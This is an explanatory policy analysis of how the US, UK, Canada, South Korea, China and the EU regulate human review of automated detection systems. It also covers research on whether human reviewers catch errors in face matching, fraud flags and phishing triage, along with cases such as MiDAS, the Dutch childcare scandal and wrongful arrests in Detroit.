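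### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI that singled out Colorado's law. According to Skadden, it told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Overriding a state statute takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, so the order cannot undo Colorado's law on its own.

GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports on a congressional draft from June that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. State rules about how a landlord or employer uses software might have survived, though lawyers would have argued about the boundary between development and use. A Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).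 Neither draft had become law by early December.

According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), states were increasingly passing their own AI laws six months after the order. A company with customers in California and Colorado should therefore plan for 1 January 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could still delay the Colorado law.

### Automated decisions in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR, including its restriction on solely automated decisions, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened that restriction from February 2026. EU law prohibits significant decisions made by software alone, with three exceptions, while British law now allows them on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including an organisation's legitimate interests, provided the organisation offers safeguards.

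The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them give their side, arrange for human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the outcome. A British bank can therefore let its software close an account that looks fraudulent, inform the customer and review the case if the customer objects, while it is less clear whether a German bank can do the same. As in the earlier payment example, this takes far fewer hours than checking every flag, but customers who don't object get no review.

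The Act created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including preventing and detecting crime, for which an organisation need not weigh its own interests against the individual's. An organisation cannot rely on a recognised interest to make a significant decision that is solely automated. A bank that wants to automate account closures must therefore rely on ordinary legitimate interests and weigh its own interests against the customer's.

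The other limit applies to automated decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. These require either explicit consent or, broadly, a contract or law that makes the decision necessary together with a substantial public interest. A supermarket whose cameras recognise a suspected shoplifter would therefore normally need an employee to decide whether to ban that person. The employee is the only check on a mistaken match before the customer is asked to leave.

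### What British law counts as meaningful involvement

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and organisations must consider how far profiling determined the result. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can do so by regulation.

The Information Commissioner's Office gives more detail in its guidance on AI, which was written for the older law, but the idea is the same in the new one. Like the EU authorities' 2018 guidelines, the guidance calls for reviewers to look at all the relevant data and have the power to overrule the software. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the office may treat their decisions as solely automated.

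That last point amounts to a record-keeping rule. Under British data protection law, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a bank whose analysts kept no notes would be in the same difficulty as Uber in Amsterdam. The law does not specifically require a bank to log its reviewers' reasons, and it sets no fixed period for keeping them, but it would be sensible to keep the notes for at least as long as a customer can bring a claim.

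### Police facial recognition in Britain

Britain has no statute specific to police facial recognition. Forces rely on their common-law powers to prevent and detect crime, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law.

The leading case is Bridges. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned the crowd while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest the following year. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The force had also failed to assess the effect on privacy adequately or to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

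On the equality duty, the force had argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court accepted that this was an important safeguard but found it insufficient, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The duty applied to the system, so a human check on each match could not discharge it. The ruling is one of the few anywhere that directly address the claim that human review makes up for an untested detector.

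The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance on live cameras in 2022. Forces should have clear criteria for watchlists and locations, and an officer, not the software, must decide whether to stop someone. Forces should immediately delete the data of people who trigger no alert. After an alert, they should delete the personal data as soon as practicable and within 31 days, unless they need it for an investigation or similar purpose.

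Quick deletion protects the crowd, but it can also destroy evidence that would help someone the cameras wrongly picked out. If officers stop a man on 1 March and he complains on 10 April, the image that caused the stop may no longer exist. Under the EU's six-month minimum, the system's logs would still be available when he complained.

The 2025 Act also changed the rules for the police, who may now take a significant decision by software alone if they tell the person and provide the same safeguards as a bank. They need not tell the person if doing so would obstruct an inquiry, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Face matching uses sensitive data, and an automated decision based on such data needs explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises it, so this change does not allow the police to let software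 order an arrest from a face match.

The Act also removed the requirement, which still applies in the EU, for police systems to log the justification each time someone consults or discloses personal data. British logs must still show who did so and when. The government reasoned that an officer who looks up a former partner would be unlikely to record the real reason. That is probably true, but the argument is less persuasive for honest officers, whose reasons would help a court reconstruct how a search led to a suspect.

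The legal basis remains contested. In January 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy brought by Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy still gave the force too much discretion over where to scan people. In December 2025 the government had opened a consultation on a dedicated law. A statute could set one rule for live cameras and searches of custody photographs. These currently depend on different policies, although both can put an innocent person under suspicion.

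### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to setting a formula for when a person must make the decision. It applies to federal departments that use software to make an administrative decision about someone, or an assessment that contributes to one. It therefore covers a tool that flags benefit claims for an officer, even though the officer makes the decision. Systems built before the June 2025 revision had until June 2026 to meet its new requirements.

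The department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about the system's purpose, data, algorithm and effects. The answers produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, and the score gives one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Typical impact | Who can decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The software alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The software alone |
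| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must take the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person must take the final decision |

At Levels III and IV, people must also be involved at specific points before the decision. Other duties increase with the level, such as outside review of the system and how detailed the explanation given to the person must be.

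A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting experts or testing its data for bias. If the answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the department may take 15% off the raw score. Suppose a benefit-fraud system scores 55%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 47%, which is Level II, so the software may now refuse a claim without a human decision.

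This gives departments a reason to test their systems and consult people. But it also means that good preparation can replace human judgement in cases near the boundary. That preparation doesn't help a claimant when a tested, well-documented system gets her case wrong, though she can still challenge the decision afterwards. The department also fills in the questionnaire about its own system, but it has to publish the result, so outsiders can question an implausible score.

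The Directive requires departments to document automated decisions but doesn't set a retention period. Federal privacy regulations normally require a department to keep personal information for at least two years after last using it for an administrative purpose. This gives a claimant four times as long as the EU's minimum to find out what information the software used. The Directive covers fraud detection systems but not national security systems.

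Canada has no equivalent federal rule for companies. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI in the private sector died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Since September 2023, Quebec has required organisations to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated, explain the main reasons for it on request, and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

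### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and broadly resembles the EU's AI Act. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in listed areas, including the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, loan screening, hiring, public services and the evaluation of school pupils. Payment-fraud monitoring is not on the list, although a system that significantly affects people's rights could come close to qualifying. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt.

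A business that offers high-impact AI must have people manage and supervise it. It must also have a risk management plan, a plan to protect users, and a way to explain the system's results and main criteria as far as is technically possible. It must document these measures and, under the implementing decree, keep the documents for five years. The documents describe how the business runs the system and don't log individual flags, so they would show that a supervisor existed but not how the supervisor handled a particular match.

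The Act's effect on human supervision will depend on which systems it covers. When it took effect, officials at the science ministry suggested that few products beyond highly automated vehicles would qualify as high-impact for now, partly because people still make the final decisions when using other products. The European Commission rejects this reasoning for the EU. If Korea continues to accept it, a company could avoid the duty to supervise a detector by showing that an employee receives its flags, and nobody would have to check whether that employee ever disagrees with one. The fines are also modest, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

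Koreans have had separate rights under the Personal Information Protection Act since March 2024. They can demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. They can also refuse the decision, and the organisation must then either not apply it or have a person process the case again. They cannot refuse a decision that rests on consent, a law or a contract, so a bank that puts fraud checks into its account terms may owe its customers only an explanation.

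### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people similar rights when an automated decision has a major effect on their interests. They can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The organisation need not involve a person unless somebody objects, and the law does not describe what a reviewer must do.

Chinese law requires an organisation to assess the impact on the people concerned before it uses their personal data for automated decisions. The organisation must keep the assessment and a record of the processing for at least three years. The Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months. The EU AI Act sets the same minimum, but for a different purpose. The Chinese logs are meant to record how a network operates and to trace security incidents, so they could show that a server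 sent a request at 10:14 without showing that the system flagged anyone. The anti-money-laundering law sets the longest period, at least ten years for customer and transaction records.

These laws also cover fraud detection, which another law makes compulsory. China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires banks and phone companies to monitor for suspicious accounts, payments and phone numbers, and to act on what they find. They can restrict or suspend a service at once, but must then give the customer the reason and a way to appeal. They must check any appeal promptly and lift the restriction immediately if the appeal is justified. This is the most specific remedy for a false positive in any of the Chinese rules, but the customer has to start the process after losing the use of a phone or bank account.

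The personal information law applies to public authorities, but they need not notify people if doing so would impede their official duties. Cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security. Neither rule requires a second person to confirm a face match, which the EU will require of most users.

### Duties on the system and duties on the decision

Some of these frameworks regulate a detection system before it flags anyone, while others apply when a decision is made about a particular person. Canada does both, because it scores the system and uses the score to determine who may make the decision.

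| Framework | Duties attach to | Human review | Records | Fraud and security tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The system | Suitable oversight, and review on appeal | Impact assessment; no period set | Fraud detection presumed high-impact; intelligence agencies exempt |
| US guidance on model risk | The system | None for individual flags | Documentation; no period set | Covered, except fixed rules and generative or agentic AI |
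| California | The decision | Opt-out, or appeal to a person | Risk assessments for at least five years | No general exemption, but most bank customer data is outside |
| Colorado | The decision | Part of the consumer's protections | Required | Covered if they materially influence a listed decision, subject to exclusions |
| UK data protection law | The decision | On request | Enough to prove compliance | Not exempt |
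| Canada's Directive | Both | Person decides at Levels III and IV | Personal information for at least two years after use | Only national security systems exempt |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | The system | People must supervise it | Safety documents for five years | National defence and security exempt |
| Korea's privacy law | The decision | If the person can and does refuse | No log of decisions specified | Not generally exempt |
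| China's privacy law | The decision | If the person refuses | Assessments for at least three years | Not exempt |

British and Californian laws about decisions apply to software whether it learned from data or follows fixed rules, so a scheme like Robodebt would have difficulty escaping them on technical grounds. Nobody has to settle in advance whether the software belongs in a high-risk category. But these laws help only if there is a decision to contest and the person knows about it. A man whom a camera flags every week, and whom officers watch for a few minutes each time before losing interest, may never receive a decision at all.

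Rules about systems can protect individuals, because an agency that has to test its cameras may find that they flag some groups too often. South Wales Police lost in Bridges partly because it had not done such a test, and officers' checks on each match did not make up for that. But these rules may not help an individual once the system has passed. A US bank can satisfy the federal guidance with a detector that performs well in validation, and the guidance gives a customer flagged by that detector no right to have anyone review the case.

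## Does human review catch the errors of detection systems?

Human review catches many of a detection system's errors, but often too few to make a poor system safe. In recent experiments, untrained volunteers rejected roughly 80% to 90% of false face matches, while professional security analysts upheld about half of false phishing alarms. Laws such as the AI Act require human oversight but don't specify what share of false flags reviewers must catch.

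### Trusting the system too much or too little

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote a definition of automation bias in which people use a system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong flag, or to overlook a real case because the system did not flag it. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, where a caseworker who has seen ten wrong flags in a row may dismiss a correct eleventh one.

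Some evidence supports the worry that warnings make reviewers too distrustful. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people recruited from German universities to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. They did better overall when they saw the verdict of software that was about 93% accurate. But when the verdict was wrong, their odds of answering correctly were about a seventh of their odds when it was right. Part of that gap may arise because faces the software misjudges are also hard for people.

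The researchers also varied what they told participants about the software's accuracy, while its real accuracy stayed the same. People who believed it was 70% accurate did better when its verdicts were wrong than those who believed it was 95% accurate, but slightly worse when its verdicts were correct.

### Professional analysts and phishing alerts

A Microsoft AI agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, a task that resembles fraud review. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial in which 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group of 52 did not. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue by labelling one malicious email harmless and one harmless email malicious.

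Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed the mislabelled malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. In a fraud system, the mistake that would harm an innocent person is a false alarm. Analysts judged the harmless email malicious 54% of the time with the agent and 48% without, a difference that chance could explain. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points.

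The control group's 48% is discouraging in itself, because those analysts had no verdict to defer to. The pay scheme probably contributed, since analysts earned four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. Fraud teams have similar incentives when their managers care mainly about missed fraud.

With the agent's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they could skip the emails it had judged harmless. Microsoft's product closes those cases without human review. That is reasonable if analysts would rarely correct the agent when it wrongly judges an email harmless, but it also means that no analyst will correct those mistakes.

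Experience and incentives affect how often people follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on easy identification tasks. When the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds little or no automation bias in studies that gave experts tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the problem for conscientious fraud analysts, though not necessarily for those who have many alerts to clear in a short time.

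### Checking face matches

American police guidelines call the examiner's review of a face search "arguably the most important" step, as *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how well untrained people do this review. Each of 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs of high-quality photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as similar, and three showed the same person. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's result.

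The volunteers accepted about 8.5% of the false matches that would pass only a lenient threshold, but 21% of those that would also pass a much stricter one. Strict software removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the reviewer with close lookalikes. In the strictest group, the share of false matches that the volunteers accepted ranged from about 17% to about 29% depending on the algorithm, although the four algorithms were similarly accurate on their own.

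A strict threshold still leaves far fewer false matches after review. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. A threshold that lets through one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with the volunteers' error rates would miss about 90 of them. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would miss about two.

The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches, so a police force that relied on them would lose many real suspects. Trained examiners would probably do better. But police often work from blurred stills and usually know what the software concluded, and both could make their review worse. The researchers chose the most similar pairs available in each group, which made the task harder than judging an average false match.

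Other information on the screen can mislead a reviewer too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 online participants a picture of a criminal and three lookalikes supposedly found by the software, with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the criminal, participants rated the face scored 98 higher than the face scored 84 (4.2 versus 3.2). But the scores did not affect whom they identified. About three-quarters of participants picked someone, and their choices were split almost equally among the three faces.

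In a second task, the researchers described one randomly chosen lookalike as having convictions for similar crimes, and participants picked that person most often. Only 14% of participants met the researchers' planned standard on an attention check, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Even so, a police force could easily hide criminal records and scores until the examiner has recorded an answer.

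### Rare cases, little time and long queues

Reviewers make more mistakes on whichever kind of case they see less often. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, found this pattern both when 20% of face pairs were mismatches and when 20% were matches. Fakes are probably far rarer than that at a real border, so the effect there may be larger.

A detection system's precision therefore affects who is harmed when reviewers become less careful. In the earlier bank example, where about 8% of flags are correct, an analyst who spends the day releasing innocent payments is likely to release some frauds as well. If better software made 95% of flags correct, far fewer innocent customers would be flagged, but the analyst would get used to upholding flags, so each of those customers might be less likely to get a careful review.

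People also overrule software that is right. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which only 10% of face pairs were mismatches. The software judged every pair correctly, but every participant who saw its answers made at least one error. Compared with participants who saw a similarity score, those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

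High volume leaves little time for each case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says content moderators may have only seconds to judge a flagged post. It also cites aviation research in which time pressure worsened automation bias, because people stop looking for evidence against the computer's answer. In banking, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that financial-crime teams spend about 27% of their hours on false alerts. The estimate comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software to those teams.

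Reviewers who take longer are not always more accurate. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which professional face examiners did worse with longer lists of candidates but were more accurate when they answered quickly. The quick answers may have been the easy cases. Managers should therefore be careful about treating minutes per flag as a measure of quality, even though an analyst with too few minutes cannot examine the evidence.

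### Can reviewers correct a discriminatory system?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. The experiment did not study detection, but participants were in much the same position as a reviewer of flags, since they had a recommendation, some facts about a person and the power to disagree.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 members of the public do timed addition and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" kind used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals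 in Italy and Germany each chose between 12 pairs of applicants, with help from one of these systems or without AI. Their earnings depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They favoured women when they worked without AI, but favoured men when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

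But they did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always accepting its advice. They also tended to favour the kind of applicant they had said they preferred before the experiment. The AI's bias therefore still influenced their decisions, but they ignored its advice often enough to add their own bias.

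These results are evidence against the idea that telling reviewers about a bias will make them resist it. But the experiment paid participants for performance, not fairness, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately, so following it was partly a rational response to the incentives. The same may be true at work, since participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer rules on when to override the AI and continuous monitoring of outcomes, because individual oversight alone is not enough.

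### Breast screening: a case where AI helps

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much better evidence that people and AI can work well together. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

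The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and which screening may have missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, so the lower rate does not prove that AI prevents interval cancers. According to epocrates, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so AI did not lead to more false alarms. Earlier analyses, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found that AI cut the reading workload by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%.

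The EDPS cites a smaller study from 2023 in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both inexperienced and experienced radiologists. This finding and the trial's can both be true, because the study measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial measured the overall result when it is usually right. A health service deciding whether to adopt the AI needs the overall result, but a patient whose scan the AI misjudges may still get a wrong reading from the radiologist.

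Fraud detection works differently from breast cancer screening. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, including those the AI rated as safe, so the software mostly determined which scans got a second reader. A bank's analysts usually see only the payments its software flags. Hospitals also learn from biopsies and later diagnoses whether they were right, whereas a bank that closes an honest customer's account may never discover its mistake. Even within medicine, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cautions that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancer detection.

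### What happened when review failed

Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in 2013 to find claimants who might have committed fraud. When a claimant's report differed from an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer, the system could treat the case as fraud. In many cases no employee reviewed the file before the agency demanded repayment and a heavy penalty.

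The state later found that most of the fully automated fraud findings it reviewed were wrong, as were many of those in which staff played some part. This suggests that adding a person at the end would not have been enough. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and repaid many claimants. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could sue for damages.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's software scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The officials could stop a family's payments, but the software did not show them why it had scored the family as high-risk, so they could not recognise or correct a score that was based on nationality.

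The software was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also applied the law so strictly that parents had to repay large sums over small errors. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, the state set up a compensation scheme, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority for how it had used nationality data.

False face matches have led to arrests even after several people checked them. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020. Argueta and colleagues report that the state police had searched 49 million photographs. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth. Police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video picked him out. A 2024 settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

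Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff for a robbery after a false match. The victim picked her from a line-up that used an old driving licence photograph, although a newer one existed. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy. The authorities later dropped the charges.

Face-matching software chooses suspects who look like the culprit, so a witness who picks the suspect from a line-up does not independently confirm the match. Argueta and colleagues tested this effect with 104 participants recruited at the University of Notre Dame. Each participant memorised a face and then viewed line-ups of six photographs. In some line-ups, the "suspect" was an innocent person whom face-matching software had ranked as the closest match in a database.

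Participants picked the innocent lookalike about 8% of the time when it came from a database of 500 photographs, 9% when it came from 5,000 and 20% when it came from 24,000. They were also somewhat more confident in their choices with the largest database than with the middle one. The participants were students who had witnessed no crime, and all the faces belonged to Black men, so the exact figures may not apply to real witnesses. But police databases are far larger, so the software has many more faces to search for a close lookalike.

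Indiana has responded with a law that took effect in 2026. After a face search identifies a suspect, police there may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The law would stop police from treating the same resemblance as two separate pieces of evidence, but it would not make reviewers better at comparing faces.

These cases show how review can fail, but not how often it does. Wrongful arrests and fraud accusations reach the courts and newspapers, but when a reviewer clears an innocent person, the case usually attracts no attention. To measure how often review fails, researchers would need a record of all flags and a reliable way to find out which were false.

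### Can an oversight rule make matters worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that these policies depend on people reliably catching errors, which they have not been shown to be able to do. If reviewers cannot do this, an oversight rule offers false reassurance and helps an agency justify a flawed system it should have rejected. Green wants agencies to provide evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

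An imperfect reviewer is often better than none. In the face-matching experiment, every false match would have stood if the volunteers had not checked the matches. But Green's objection concerns the decision to use the system in the first place. Suppose a benefits agency would reject software that wrongly accused 1,000 people a year, but approves it because caseworkers will review each flag. If they catch 80% of the errors, 200 people still face a false accusation, and if they catch half, 500 do. The agency needs to know which figure is closer to judge whether its decision was sensible.

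Sterz and colleagues are more optimistic and set out four conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS also adopts in a slightly different form:

- **Power to change the outcome.** Advisers in Poland's employment service could formally override software that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some managers discouraged or forbade it.
- **Enough knowledge of the case and the system.** The Dutch officials lacked this because they did not know the reasons for a score.
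- **Control over one's own actions.** This includes being able to pay attention, which is difficult in a monotonous job.
- **Suitable intentions.** The volume targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked against this.

The list helps explain why a review failed, but a review that meets all four conditions can still fail, because even a well-informed, attentive examiner with full authority may mistake one person for another.

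### How to test whether reviewers catch errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check oversight. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether reviewers have had training, whether someone has told them about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the Polish system might have passed a check for an override function. An auditor could instead give reviewers cases that include known errors and count how many they catch. This tests whether oversight works, but it takes expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to another.

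Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment only where the checklist leaves doubt. That would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. For systems that can deprive people of their income or liberty, requiring at least a small experiment every time would be safer. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also argues for mandatory testing. It acknowledges that oversight sometimes works, as when British child welfare workers corrected bad algorithmic advice, but describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

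Airport security tests its staff during normal work. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-ray scans of real bags and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted the threat. The EDPS recommends such tests because they keep people alert when real threats are rare. A benefits agency could run similar tests with closed cases in which an appeal cleared the claimant, after removing names and anything that revealed the outcome.

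The EDPS also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, and that two people assess important cases without knowing each other's answer. It is more cautious about reviewing only a sample of decisions, because a sample can reveal a pattern of errors but does not help people whose cases are not selected. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police accepted its rating 95% of the time. That rate is a reason to investigate, but, as with fraud flags, it proves little unless the auditor knows how often the system is right.

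An agency can run a basic test in about eight hours of staff time, at five minutes per file. Suppose it adds 100 known false flags to its caseworkers' queue and they reject 80. The true catch rate is then probably between 71% and 87%. To find out whether the flag itself is misleading people, the agency would also have to give some caseworkers the same files without the flag. Detecting a rise in wrongly upheld cases from 20% to 30% would take roughly 300 reviews in each group, or about 50 hours in total. The agency should repeat the test when it changes its software or threshold, since Edakoth and colleagues found that both affect how many errors people catch.

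## Where do the requirements overlap, and where do they conflict?

Suppose a company sells the same anomaly detector to three customers. The detector learns what ordinary activity looks like and gives a high score to anything unusual. A bank runs it on card payments, a benefits agency on claims, and a police force on possible suspects in a series of hotel burglaries. Marta, who works in seaside hotels every summer, has done nothing wrong, but all three systems flag her. Her card is being used 400 kilometres from home, her claim shows a new address and an irregular income, and her movements match the dates of the burglaries.

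The software makes the same kind of mistake each time, but Marta's position under EU law depends on who is using it. The table assumes a new system in use after 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply:

| | Bank, card payments | Benefits agency, claims | Police, suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act status | Not high-risk | High-risk | High-risk; banned if it predicts crime from profiling alone |
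| Human review | GDPR Article 22, if the decision is serious | AI Act oversight and GDPR Article 22 | AI Act oversight and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive |
| Records and retention | No AI Act logs; evidence of GDPR compliance; money-laundering assessments for five years after the customer leaves | Logs for at least six months; case files under national law | Logs for at least six months; records of who looked up data, for a period set by national law |
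| Accountable role | Management body for technology risk; compliance manager and compliance officer for money laundering; usually a data protection officer | Data protection officer | Data protection officer |
| Notice to Marta | General privacy information; an explanation if software decided alone; nothing about a money-laundering report | That the agency uses the system; an explanation of an adverse decision | General information, which national law can restrict |

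The bank can harm Marta fastest, by declining her card in a town where she knows nobody, yet it has the fewest duties under the AI Act. It also has the most named people in charge, because financial law requires them for other reasons. The police have many formal duties, but Marta is least likely to learn that they have flagged her.

The company's marketing also matters, because advertising the detector for all three purposes makes it high-risk. For credit-scoring systems that also have other purposes, the European Commission's draft guidelines would limit the compliance check to the high-risk purpose. By the same logic, the check would not cover the bank's use.

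### How the law reduces duplication

A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act for banking and payments* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions. The laws it names concern capital, consumer credit, mortgages and payment services. Most of the conflicts Marta would face come from data protection and money-laundering law.

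Banks can meet some AI Act duties by following financial services law. This does nothing for the payment detector, which has no high-risk duties to meet, but it helps with a high-risk system such as credit scoring. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text contains three main forms of relief:

- A bank that builds its own system can meet most of the quality management duty through its existing governance rules (Article 17(4)). It must still follow the AI Act on managing risks, monitoring the system in use and reporting serious incidents.
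- It keeps the system's logs with its other financial records, whether it is the provider or the deployer (Articles 19(2) and 26(6)).
- A bank that uses a system meets the duty to monitor it by following the same governance rules (Article 26(5)).

Article 26(5) treats banks that follow financial governance rules as fulfilling "the monitoring obligation", but it does not extend this relief to the requirements to report a risky system and stop using it. A bank with reason to think that its credit scores discriminate should assume that it still has to report the problem and suspend the system. Financial governance rules exist largely to keep banks sound, so following them is weak evidence that a bank is watching for unfairness to its customers.

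Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The agency and the police must therefore assess their detectors, but the bank does not have to assess its payment detector. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

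The agency and the police will usually also need a data protection impact assessment. The 2024 version of the Act required deployers to complement that document with the fundamental rights assessment. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers can refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them. The agency could reuse its description of the data and the security measures, but it might have to write a new section on what happens to a family whose benefit is mistakenly stopped for six weeks.

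Reusing assessments saves work but has drawbacks. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or the provider's, but a provider in another country may not know that half the claimants in Marta's town work seasonally. A cross-reference may also point the market surveillance authority to a document it has never received, since organisations don't normally send data protection assessments to a regulator. Article 27 is also missing from the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

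Manufacturers can also avoid duplication by combining the AI Act's technical documentation with the documents that product law requires. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission power to limit AI Act duties where product safety law offers equal or better protection. By 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk rules apply to products, the Commission must specify which systems and duties are affected. It may not lower the overall level of protection.

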